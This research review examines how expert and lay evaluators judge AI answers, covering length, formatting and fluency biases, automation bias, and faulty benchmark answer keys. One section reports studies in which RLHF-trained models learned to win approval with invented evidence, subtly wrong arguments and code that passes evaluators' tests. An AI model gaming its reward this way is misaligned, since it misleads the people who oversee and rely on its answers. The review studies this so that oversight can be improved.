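| Half the length | 121 | 133 | 386 | 268 |
| One minor factual error | 17 | 25 | 67 | 55 |
| Several minor factual errors | 59 | 138 | 276 | 138 |
| Several major factual errors | 66 | 270 | 621 | 341 |
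| Spelling mistakes | 50 | 24 | 269 | 194 |
| Grammatical mistakes | 76 | 54 | 711 | 416 |

The graduates penalized major errors much more than the crowd workers did. By the graduates' ratings, a correct answer would beat one with several major errors 83% of the time, compared with 59% by the crowd workers'. But the graduates' ratings are rough. Each version appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons, so a rating could easily be off by 50 points.

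### Length

Halving the length of a correct answer hurt it about as much with graduates as with crowd workers. Wu and Aji nevertheless report that graduates had the weakest preference for long answers, on the grounds that they chose them least often. But graduates also declared more ties, which lowers the share of long answers chosen. In the ratings, short versions scored an average of 154 points below their long counterparts with graduates and 93 points below with crowd workers.

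That comparison is also unfair to the graduates, because the crowd workers' verdicts were so erratic that all their ratings are close together. A fairer comparison looks at the effects of length and accuracy within each group. Among crowd workers, halving the length of a correct answer lowered its rating nearly twice as much as adding several major errors. Among graduates, it lowered the rating half as much as adding the errors did. Even so, graduates rated a long answer with one minor error above a short correct one, by a margin that means the long answer would win about 65% of the time.

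Wu and Aji also had people judge accuracy separately from helpfulness and language. Graduates still rated long answers 140 points above short ones for accuracy, although neither contained a mistake. A longer answer may deserve to win overall, but this gap looks like a real bias, unless the graduates took "accurate" to mean "complete".

Lay raters also tended to prefer longer answers in Watts, Gumma and colleagues' *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of chatbot answers in ten Indian languages. When one answer was 40 to 100 words longer than the other, people chose it slightly more often than GPT-4, which chose it about 60% of the time. These were ordinary answers, so some of the longer ones were probably better.

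Researchers can try to separate the effect of length from that of quality statistically. *Skewed Score* (2025) describes a model of graders' choices that includes the difference in length between two answers and estimates how strongly each grader responds to it. The accuracy of that estimate depends on how well the model accounts for quality. Experiments that deliberately change the length provide stronger evidence, and Yang and colleagues ran one with practising lawyers.

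In the original comparisons, the draft meant to be better was also longer 99.3% of the time. Lawyers preferred it in about 67% of cases, but they could have been responding to quality, length or both. The researchers therefore asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their pairs again, with the better draft unchanged and the weaker one rewritten by Claude Opus 4.6 to exceed it in length by about as much as it had previously fallen short. The better draft's win rate on these pairs fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

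Suppose that quality adds Q to the better draft's chance of winning, and that being longer adds L while being shorter subtracts L:

before: 0.5 + Q + L = 0.703

after: 0.5 + Q − L = 0.437

Solving these gives L = 13.3 percentage points and Q = 7.0 points. If both drafts had been the same length, the better one would have won about 57% of the time. About two-thirds of its original advantage was associated with length. With only 12 lawyers, the estimates are imprecise (the 95% confidence interval for L is 6 to 21 points). The longer rewrites may also have contained more useful analysis, so Yang and colleagues don't call the whole effect a bias.

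The result still weakens the case for comparing legal drafts instead of scoring them with a rubric. Comparisons matched the intended order more often than rubric scores did, but much of that lead may have come from differences in length. The lawyers also seem to have responded to which draft was longer, not how much longer, since their success rate stayed between 64% and 71% whether the difference was small or very large. A typical pair differed by about 600 words, and the lawyers took a median of less than two minutes per comparison, which is hardly enough time to read both drafts carefully.

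### Order

The evidence on answer order is much more limited. Watts and colleagues repeated a tenth of their comparisons with the two answers swapped, and the verdict stayed the same more than 90% of the time. Each verdict combined three raters' judgments, so individual raters may have been less consistent. But order can't have decided many of the verdicts, and some of the changes were probably ordinary inconsistency.

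Wu and Aji describe the crowd workers as almost unbiased in one place and as clearly favouring the first answer in another. They found that graduates favoured the second answer. The full set of comparisons included every pair in both orders, which cancels out differences in quality, but a random sample of 200 would contain only about four pairs in both orders. The graduates may therefore have favoured the second answer because it was better more often.

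The same ambiguity affects MultiPref, a larger collection of 10,461 comparisons of answers from six models, each judged by two crowd workers and two screened experts. Jha (2026) reports in *Whose Gold?* that MultiPref's labels favour the second answer by 1.78 to 1. Annotators could tend to choose the second answer, or the better answer may have been placed second more often, so even the direction of any order effect among specialists is uncertain.

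### Fluency

If polished writing hides mistakes, we would expect evaluators to penalize bad grammar more than false statements. The crowd workers did, though only slightly. Graduates took off five times as many points for several major factual errors as for bad grammar, but only 25 points for a single minor error. The mistakes evaluators meet in practice are more like an invented name in a fluent sentence than like the major errors, which included advice to take up "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga.

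Content also affected how the graduates judged the writing. When they rated language alone, major factual errors lowered an answer's score by 99 points and spelling mistakes lowered it by 70. Their overall opinion of an answer may have influenced their language ratings, which should not have depended on facts.

Experts can overlook subtle errors even in AI answers about their own work. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) watched ten scientists judge AI answers to questions about papers the scientists had written. The scientists readily noticed answers that were wrong or incomplete, but they were more likely to overlook subtle fabrications and faulty citations until they worked through a list of 20 kinds of error. The study had no comparison group, so a second look may have helped as much as the list did.

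Specialist knowledge helped evaluators catch other mistakes. In an earlier phase, an answer about testing a microphone array left out the main test. A model developer noted only that the answer lacked detail, while an expert recognised that the sequence of tests was wrong.

Readers don't always prefer polished writing. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), readers chose between research abstracts written by people, edited by AI, or written by AI. When they had to guess the author, no version had a significant advantage. The AI-edited version became the favourite only when readers knew who had written what, and it then received 55% of choices. None of these studies tested whether training a model to win human approval makes its mistakes sound more plausible.

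### Formatting, and when a preference is a bias

Formatting is easier to isolate than fluency because the words can stay almost the same. For *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), an AI model wrote the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a notation for headings, bullet points and bold type. Soumik and a volunteer chose between the two versions of 30 answers and preferred markdown 57% of the time. Four of the study's five AI judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time.

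Soumik concludes that the AI judges are biased because people don't share their strong preference for markdown. But with only 60 human verdicts, the true figure for people could be from about 45% to 70%, and two readers can't represent everyone. The AI judges' preference was strongest in mathematical and factual answers and weakest in creative writing. Soumik accepts that headings and lists may make technical material easier to read.

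Other evaluators treat formatting as part of good work. Watts and colleagues looked through their raters' choices and found that people tended to like well-formatted answers with everyday language and examples. Yang and colleagues had a senior lawyer suggest layout changes to the legal drafts over two rounds, so that the drafts would meet other senior lawyers' expectations. A doctor checking a list of doses might prefer a table because it makes mistakes easier to see.

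Whether such a preference is a bias depends on what readers are asked. Soumik's readers chose the version they would rather read and use, and someone who likes bullet points can fairly choose the version that has them. If they had been asked which version was more accurate, letting bullet points influence their answer would have been a mistake, just as it was a mistake for graduates to rate a short correct answer as less accurate than a long one.

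Developers can turn a reasonable preference into a bias by treating it as a measure of something else. If lawyers prefer memos with headings because they find them easier to scan, a reward model trained on their choices might score a weak argument higher for having headings. Researchers could check how far the preference is justified by testing whether people find information faster, or make fewer mistakes, when a memo has headings. They could test preferences about length the same way.

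### How far specialists agree

Soumik's two readers agreed on only 53% of the pairs, barely more than chance. The graduates in Wu and Aji's study also agreed very little with the other judges. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The graduates' kappa was 0.08 with the crowd workers, 0.09 with GPT-4 and 0.14 with Claude-1. The two models' kappa with each other was 0.51.

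Specialists do better when they have more time and work in their own field. For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI asked professionals to compare pieces of work from their own occupations without telling them whether a person or a model had produced each one. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, and pairs of experts agreed 71% of the time. If the two outcomes were equally common, that would be a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.42. An automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time.

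Experts who share a bias, such as a liking for longer reports, don't make mistakes independently, so estimating their accuracy from how often they agree makes them look more accurate than they are. If their mistakes were independent and every comparison had a correct answer, 71% agreement would imply that each expert was right about 82% of the time, because 0.82² + 0.18² is about 0.71.

Physicians also disagree when they grade medical answers against a fixed list of criteria. HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, includes 60,896 physician grades of whether an answer met a given criterion. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) compared a sample of these grades with those of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and found a macro-F1 of 0.71. This measure weights "met" and "not met" verdicts equally. Perfect agreement scores 1, and coin flips score at most about 0.5.

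Physicians don't disagree mainly because some are stricter than others. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found that 81.8% of the variation remained after accounting for the physician and the criterion. No physician graded the same case twice, so the analysis can't separate a physician's settled view of a case from a passing impression.

In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, two groups of physicians graded the same answers. Their agreement was substantial overall but uneven. Many of the answers that were hardest to grade were plausible but didn't say when to seek emergency care, which drugs to avoid or how to follow up. A physician can fill in these gaps from experience and credit the answer with advice that a patient wouldn't find in it.

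Jha's analysis of MultiPref compares experts directly with crowd workers. In the 2,885 comparisons where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers did too, the experts and the crowd still gave different verdicts 23.6% of the time and chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. These were probably the easier items, since the two experts disagreed on half of all items in the collection. The data include no ground truth, so they can't show which group was more biased.

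Crowd workers and experts still ranked the six models identically, but Jha warns that this isn't very reassuring because the models were fairly far apart. Switching from crowd workers to experts moved a model's share of wins by up to 2.8 points. With ten evenly spaced models, the switch would have an 86% chance of changing the ranking. Reward models could be more affected because they learn from individual verdicts rather than rankings, although Jha didn't train any to check. All three AI judges that Jha tested agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 4 to 7 points. A developer who replaces experts with an AI judge may therefore lose some of what the experts contributed.

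### Novelty

Research ideas are hard for experts to judge, because an idea can look original and promising on paper and still fail. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto paid 49 researchers in language technology $300 each to write a proposal for a new way of prompting language models. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. Another model then rewrote all the proposals in a uniform style, and in a small test experts could no longer tell the AI proposals from the human ones.

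Seventy-nine researchers, paid $25 a review, assessed the ideas without knowing their source. They rated the AI ideas as significantly more novel than the human ones and perhaps slightly less feasible. The controls make it unlikely that topic or prose style explains these ratings. But the reviewers had no experimental results to judge, and some said their scores assumed the experiments would work.

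In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), the same team then had people carry out the ideas. Each of 43 researchers received a random AI or human idea from topics they had chosen. They spent an average of 103 hours on it and wrote a short paper. They could change details of the experiments but not the central method. Another 58 researchers reviewed the results blind, for $50 a review. The table shows average scores out of 10 for the 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas.

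| | Human ideas, proposal | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, proposal | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas ended up scoring slightly lower, but with 43 projects this final difference was not statistically significant. A separate analysis that counted each of the 181 reviews individually found significant differences on most measures, but reviews of the same project aren't independent evidence. The study is therefore good evidence that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, but much weaker evidence that the human ideas were better.

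The drop in effectiveness scores makes sense, since reviewers could now see whether the method worked. The drop in novelty scores is harder to explain, because carrying out an idea doesn't make it less original. Perhaps a finished paper made it easier to see how little a method differed from existing ones. Reviewers of the papers paid much more attention to missing comparisons with earlier work, weak experiments and methods that needed a lot of computing power.

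Some proposals also included more work than anyone could finish in three months. One reviewer was impressed by an AI idea's plan to have native speakers of several languages rate the results. The researcher who carried out the idea used an AI judge instead, and a later reviewer counted that as a weakness. Six AI ideas lost planned human evaluations in this way, but excluding those ideas didn't change the main result. There is also little sign that people did worse work on the AI ideas. They spent about 94 hours on each AI idea and 113 on each human idea, but reviewers rated the code as equally good and the papers as almost equally faithful to the original proposals.

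The way the AI system chose its ideas may partly explain this. It generated 4,000 candidates on each topic, removed duplicates and used a model to pick the most promising. Si and colleagues had chosen that model because it could predict which papers a conference had accepted. Picking the best-looking candidates from a large pool favours those that look better than they are, much as an auction favours the most optimistic bidder (the winner's curse). Developers who use expert ratings to select among many AI outputs could have the same problem, even if the experts make only small errors on each output.

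Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, so these results don't show how good AI research ideas are now. They are better evidence about the reviewers, whose scores for the proposals mostly correlated only weakly with the scores given after the work was done. Among the AI ideas, the proposals that reviewers had found most exciting tended to do worse. There were no lay reviewers for comparison, so expertise may have reduced the error without removing it. The reviewers were paid the same whether or not their predictions came true, so it is unclear whether a reward for accuracy would have made them more sceptical.

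## Do experts paid for accuracy catch convincing wrong answers?

When a developer trains a language model on people's approval, whatever those people approved becomes more common in the model's answers, including mistakes they failed to notice. By contrast, loan applicants may hide their debts, but what one loan officer overlooked last month doesn't change loan applications as a whole.

Training a language model can also remove a warning sign that experts rely on. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) describes the "smell" that gives experienced mathematicians a first impression of a proof. When people lack good mathematical intuition, their proofs usually contain enough superficial faults to make a reader suspicious before checking any steps. A language model can write a proof that has none of those faults but contains a serious error in the middle.

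### How approval and correctness come apart

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. The true reward is correctness, the human reward is a hurried person's verdict, and the training reward is an automatic score that approximates that verdict.

The training reward reproduces people's oversights and adds some errors of its own. During training the model produces many answers, and those with high scores become more likely. Learning to answer correctly raises the model's score, but when a question is too hard for it, the score can still rise if its wrong answers become more persuasive. People then approve more answers although no more of them are correct. This can happen without the developer intending it or the model planning to deceive anyone.

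Suppose evaluators approve 30% of clumsy wrong answers and 70% of polished ones. If 80% of a model's wrong answers are clumsy, the false approval rate is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 70% = 38%. If training changes the mix so that 80% are polished, the rate rises to 62%, even though the evaluators are as good as before at judging each kind.

### Paid readers and programmers

Wen and colleagues tested this with their 35 readers and ten student programmers. They had hired 45 readers and 20 programmers, but after ten practice items each, they dropped those who were careless, cheated or simply agreed with the model. Both groups had money at stake. The programmers earned $9 for a correct verdict they were certain of and $1 for a wrong one, though they could also earn more by overstating their confidence.

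The reading model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. The researchers trained it in two ways, using either a reward that imitated earlier evaluators' verdicts on such arguments or one that imitated ordinary chatbot users' preferences. For programming, the researchers first watched people check code. People wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. Passing those tests predicted people's verdicts better than the program's correctness did (correlations of 0.59 and 0.49).

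Evaluators judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. The last row of the table covers only questions the model got wrong both times.

| | Reading, earlier evaluators' verdicts | Reading, chatbot users' preferences | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approvals (points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
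| Wrong outputs approved, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The model's own accuracy barely changed. False approvals rose by 24 points in each reading experiment and by 18 in programming.

Greater leniency alone can't explain the first column. About half of the reading answers were correct, so anyone with some ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones should have been wrong less than half the time, however strict or lenient they were. After training, the readers did no better than chance and perhaps worse.

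The evaluators also kept trying after the model was trained. The readers used their full three minutes both before and after, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Most individuals got worse, including nine of the ten programmers, so the result wasn't due to a few gullible people.

### What misled them

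The reading model gave invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, the evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and an argument might start out supporting one answer and end up supporting the other. After training, the arguments supported one answer throughout, cited plausible statistics or passages that seemed to back it, and contained subtler errors about cause and effect. Readers also became more likely to approve wrong answers with complete confidence.

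The programs changed in a similar way. They had fewer of the faults that programmers look for first, such as crashing on an unusual input. They were also harder to follow, so evaluators relied more on running tests, and wrong programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote. One program passed all four of its evaluator's tests but only 27% of the full set.

When the researchers also trained the models on the true reward as a check, accuracy improved and false approvals rose much less. The reading model's explanations were often unconvincing, because training had not rewarded it for explaining well, and many readers said they were unsure. These results suggest that the flawed training reward caused the problem, rather than training in general.

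### How far the result can be trusted

Many of the people Wen and colleagues call experts were students. The readers had three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read. Both models had about seven billion parameters and were far weaker than current ones. The researchers suggest testing people of different abilities.

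The training had a more serious problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found faults in the reading experiment's code when they set out to build on it, and they describe them in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. The automatic judge never saw the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. The model being trained saw only the beginning of each story, which in about 87% of cases wasn't enough to answer the question. When they repeated the original training, the model picked the same answer letter about 98% of the time and argued for it.

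Chandna and colleagues then gave both the model and the judge the full story, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the training reward no longer rose at the expense of correctness. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern didn't return. They repeated only the version based on chatbot users' preferences, and they didn't ask people to judge the new outputs.

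*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who argue that training software commonly cuts long texts, and that they withheld the story from one of the judges because a person in a hurry can't check a long source either. This is partly fair, but the human readers, unlike the automatic judge, could at least search the passage for a quotation. A developer would also normally avoid asking a model about a story it hasn't been given.

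The faults therefore weaken the claim that ordinary training makes models misleading more than they weaken the claim that paid people are easy to mislead. The readers could see the whole passage and stood to earn a bonus, yet they approved about two-thirds of the wrong answers. The programming result also holds up better. Chandna and colleagues found that the training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code, but they would be surprised if this explained most of the effect. However, the result comes from only ten students, and the increase in their error rate was barely significant (p = 0.049).

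*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also supports the general worry about training. In its experiment, RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. On one of its benchmarks, RLHF also made empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements more common. The experiment shows that satisfaction and misleading language can rise together, but not how often an expert would have noticed.

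### Specialists with more time

Specialists who can take their time do much better than the readers did. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI systems on research problems whose solutions nobody has published. For *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), 30 specialists met for two days to referee 39 AI-written proofs. At least two of them assessed each proof without knowing which system had written it. Seven of the ten problems had at least one proof that was correct or needed only minor repairs.

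The referees often found proofs with meticulous detail on the routine steps and too little on the hardest one. The crucial claim might be described as a standard argument, or attributed to a paper that didn't contain it. A hurried reader could easily take the detail as a sign of care. The referees also noticed that several solutions to one problem copied terminology, and even labels, from an earlier paper without citing it.

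Even mathematicians find AI proofs hard to check. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, told Scientific American that the project's first round had shown this (*As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*). He described the reaction to one kind of error as "No human who would know what all these words mean would make this mistake!" According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, OpenAI was confident in one of its proofs from that round until experts judged it incorrect.

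Specialists in other fields have also resisted polished answers:

- **Law.** For *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), language models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. The examining committee gave them excellent marks for style and still caught invented statutes and real provisions applied to the wrong point.
- **Unsolved questions.** In *UQ* (2025), an automated checker screened answers to questions that nobody had solved, and subject experts or the people who had asked the questions reviewed those that passed. Reviewers accepted at least four answers from one model. They often rejected others because the references didn't exist, which the checker had missed. In the hardest subset they examined three approved answers and rejected all three.

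These results suggest that fluent writing doesn't fool everyone, but they mostly record errors that experts caught. Apart from the programming tests, few of these tasks offer a way to find an error that every referee missed. None of the studies compared experts paid for accuracy with experts who weren't, so the better results may come from knowledge, time, or instructions to look for faults.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues observed ten scientists, all of whom compared the AI's answers with the papers in question, but only one set out to check the citations. The others came across the bad citations by chance. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), evaluators relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser, and often confused correctness with relevance or consistency. That study was exploratory and didn't isolate the effect of difficulty. In the third round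 of First Proof, in October 2026, referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026). Separate scores may make referees less likely to give credit for bad mathematics because it is well written.

A solution with a correct final answer can also contain a mistake. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 step-by-step solutions to difficult physics questions from three models released in 2026 or shortly before. Of the 154 solutions with the right answer, 24 contained a false step. In a pilot, pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 86% of the time on whether the reasoning contained an error, but only 43% of the time on where the first error was. A bonus for judging the final answer gives evaluators no reason to look for such errors, although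 a physicist who reused the method might get a wrong result.

### When the model is right and the expert is wrong

Besides approving wrong answers, evaluators can also reject right ones, and this becomes more likely when the model's knowledge exceeds theirs.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems contributed by specialists. Each had a known answer that was hard to guess, and a typical problem would take a leading expert in the area about a day or less. The researchers at first thought that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had failed several problems that it had in fact solved. When they went back to the contributors, they found subtle errors in the contributors' own solutions. Astra was right in every disputed case, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

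These specialists chose their own problems, often adapting them from their own papers, and had far more time than a rater gets. They still made mistakes, and simply comparing their answers with the model's would have counted those mistakes against the model. If Astra had given the same wrong answer as a specialist, nobody would have had a reason to recheck it. Such a match is unlikely when answers are this hard to guess, but some contributors had used AI to help solve their problems, so a few mistakes may have had a common source.

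### Faulty answer keys

Yeadon and colleagues, most of them at Durham University, reported a similar problem in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts. They examined 99 of its physics questions and judged 16 of the official answers to be wrong or physically impossible.

A larger audit led from Yale found many more problems. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun et al., 2026) had professors and graduate researchers review questions in their own subfields from six physics benchmarks. The audit counted a question as faulty if its answer was wrong, but also if it was ambiguous or left out a necessary assumption. In medicine, *From Small to Large* (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 audit the answers to 612 questions, mostly questions that leading models disagreed on or that every model missed. The paper counted an answer as faulty if it was wrong, outdated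 or ambiguous, or if another answer was equally good.

| Questions | Number | Judged faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics (Durham) | 99 | 16 (16%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics (Yale) | 202 | at least 86 (43%) |
| CMT-Benchmark, condensed matter theory | 50 | 30 (60%) |
| CritPt, research-level physics | 56 | 21 (38%) |
| Medical questions | 612 | 125 (20%) |

The two figures for Humanity's Last Exam differ largely because the Yale team counted unclear questions as well as wrong answers, while the Durham team had already removed some unsuitable questions. The Yale figure is a minimum because the experts reviewed only the 98 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had failed on every attempt. The medical figure is probably higher than the share of faulty answers in the whole set, because the audit concentrated on disputed questions. Ansari and colleagues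 also cite a 2025 audit by the research organisation FutureHouse, which estimated that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam were wrong.

Errors in an answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose 5% of the key's answers are wrong, and a model's mistakes are unrelated to them. If the model is right 60% of the time, graders using the key will reject about 43% of its answers, and only 7% of those rejections will be mistaken. If the model is right 98% of the time, they will reject about 7% of its answers, and 71% of those rejections will be mistaken.

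The Yale results fit this pattern. On four of the benchmarks, the experts reviewed 250 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed. In 143 cases the question or its official answer was faulty, and in 95 an automatic grader had rejected a correct answer, often because it was written in a different form. The model was wrong in only 12. Removing or repairing the faulty questions raised its score on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam from 47% to 79%, although the two scores cover different sets of questions.

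The audits have weaknesses too. The Yale experts could see the model's answers, so a persuasive wrong answer may have convinced some of them that the answer key was wrong. For CritPt they worked out their own solutions, which is a better safeguard. The medical auditor didn't see the other models' answers, and a second reviewer was told to defend the official answer. But no doctor checked the results, and an AI auditor may make the same mistakes as the other models. All of these audits are also more likely to find errors that count against models than errors that favour them.

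A faulty answer key can make expert evaluators look easier to fool than they are. Suppose the key marks 100 answers as wrong, but 20 of them are right. An expert who approves those 20, along with 16 of the 80 wrong answers, appears to have a false approval rate of 36%, when her true rate is 20%. If her bonus depends on matching the key, she also loses money for the 20 correct approvals.

The answer key may influence the verdict itself. Yeadon and colleagues gave seven AI judges correct physics solutions along with a false answer that the instructions described as correct. The judges reported an error in these solutions 58 percentage points more often than when they had the true answer. In 83% of the new reports, they placed the supposed error in the middle of the derivation rather than at the end. When the researchers instead told the judges that a solution's wrong answer was correct, the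 judges reported errors 66 points less often. The experiment didn't include human judges, but the estate agents and lawyers whose judgments shifted towards an irrelevant number give some reason to expect that people would do the same.

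## Do experts correct an AI's verdict when it is wrong?

The evaluators described so far mostly judged an AI's answer from scratch. Increasingly, evaluators start from an AI's verdict, such as a mark, a diagnosis or a list of faults in another model's answer, and correct it where necessary. They can make two kinds of error. Automation bias is accepting a machine's suggestion when the evidence at hand shows it is wrong. Undue rejection, which researchers often call algorithm aversion, is overriding or discounting a suggestion that deserved more weight. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, warns about both.

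An experiment in which every AI suggestion is wrong can detect only automation bias. Suppose an AI is right in 90% of cases and a reviewer working alone is right in 75%. If she ignores the AI, its errors won't mislead her, but she will make two and a half times as many mistakes as it does.

### Pilots and accountability

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning. Cockpit automation is usually right, so a pilot who has seen it work hundreds of times has little reason to keep checking it against the other instruments. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners, and that training and instructions don't prevent it.

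The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues tested whether accountability reduces automation bias. In an experiment published in 2000, students did a simulated flying task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Those who expected to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, showed less bias than the others. In an earlier experiment by the same group, telling professional pilots that they would be accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, but careful people may simply be more likely to feel that way.

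Introducing accountability may make the most difference where there is none. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) described a study of service workers who didn't check AI-generated content, mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

### The same wrong mark with two labels

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, tested whether teachers would correct a wrong mark. Each of 1,339 Greek teachers saw one piece of student work in their own subject, with a checklist that showed which of its five parts were correct. The work already had a mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw work with four correct parts, which deserved 8, so the mark was too harsh. Others saw work with only one correct part, which deserved 2, so the mark was too lenient. The researchers randomly told each teacher that the mark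 came from either a colleague or an AI grading system. The teachers then gave their own mark.

The main measure was the fairness gap:

fairness gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

A teacher who left the 5 unchanged had a gap of 3, and one who corrected it fully had a gap of 0.

| | Harsh mark (5 instead of 8) | Lenient mark (5 instead of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap, mark labelled as a colleague's | 1.38 | 1.93 |
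| Average gap, mark labelled as an AI's | 1.58 | 1.81 |
| Adjusted effect of the AI label (95% confidence interval) | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the mark was too harsh, the AI label made the gap 22% larger, after adjusting for the teachers' subjects, counties, age and experience, among other things. The unadjusted averages differ by about 14%. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. In an analysis of both groups together, the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient marks, which is better evidence of an asymmetry.

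The label accounts for only a small part of the teachers' error. Even when they thought a colleague had given the harsh mark, the average gap was almost half the original three-point error. For lenient marks it was about two-thirds. Some of this is probably anchoring, but every teacher saw a suggested mark, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the suggested 5 from ordinary marking habits, such as giving a weak student a few points for effort. The same team registered a separate trial, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (2025), designed to include teachers who see no AI mark.

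The teachers said they distrusted AI but still accepted its harsh mistakes. After marking, they rated the grader's ability, fairness, responsibility and other qualities, and on average they rated the AI lower than the colleague. They were also mildly unwilling to let AI grade at all (−1.0 on a scale from −5 to +5). "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant," Megalokonomou told the journalist Eric Dolan for *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (2026). In Monash University's *AI blind spot*, she suggested that people take strictness as a sign of competence.

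For lenient marks, teachers' ratings of the grader fit their behaviour, since those who thought poorly of it corrected its marks more fully. The explanation for harsh marks is less certain. Goulas and colleagues attribute 73% of the label's effect to perceived ability and 47% to perceived responsibility, so the two shares must overlap. But they contradict themselves on ability, reporting in one place that teachers thought the harsh AI was more able than the harsh colleague and in another that they thought it was less able. Teachers also gave their ratings after marking, so some may have been justifying a decision they had already made.

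More experienced teachers were not significantly better at resisting the AI label. The effect on harsh marks was clearest among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology, and close to zero among the rest. The estimates for these groups overlap, though, so the differences between them are tentative.

The researchers gave €0.50 to charity for each completed survey, which took about seven minutes, but offered no reward for accuracy. A bonus might well have helped on this task, because teachers could work out the fair mark by counting with the checklist on the screen.

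### Junior and senior doctors

Medical experiments give a clearer comparison between juniors and seniors. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to sort mammograms into standard categories by how suspicious they looked. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. It was right on the first ten, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and then wrong on 12 of the next 40.

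In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulging arteries) in 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. The table shows both sets of results.

| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms rated correctly when the AI was right | 79.7% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
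| Mammograms rated correctly when the AI was wrong | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |
| Brain scans rated clear without AI | 63.3% | 60.0% | 63.3% |
| The same scans rated clear after a false AI finding | 23.3% | 46.7% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both studies, but in the mammogram study it made little difference when the AI was right. Even the most experienced group of radiologists misjudged more than half of the mammograms that the AI got wrong.

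The mammogram figures are a poor guide to what happens in hospitals, because the AI was simulated and was wrong on 30% of the later scans. They also compare wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with no suggestions, so part of the drop comes from losing good advice. The aneurysm study does compare the same scans with and without AI, but with only three readers at each level, it can't show that experts in general would resist wrong suggestions as its three experts did.

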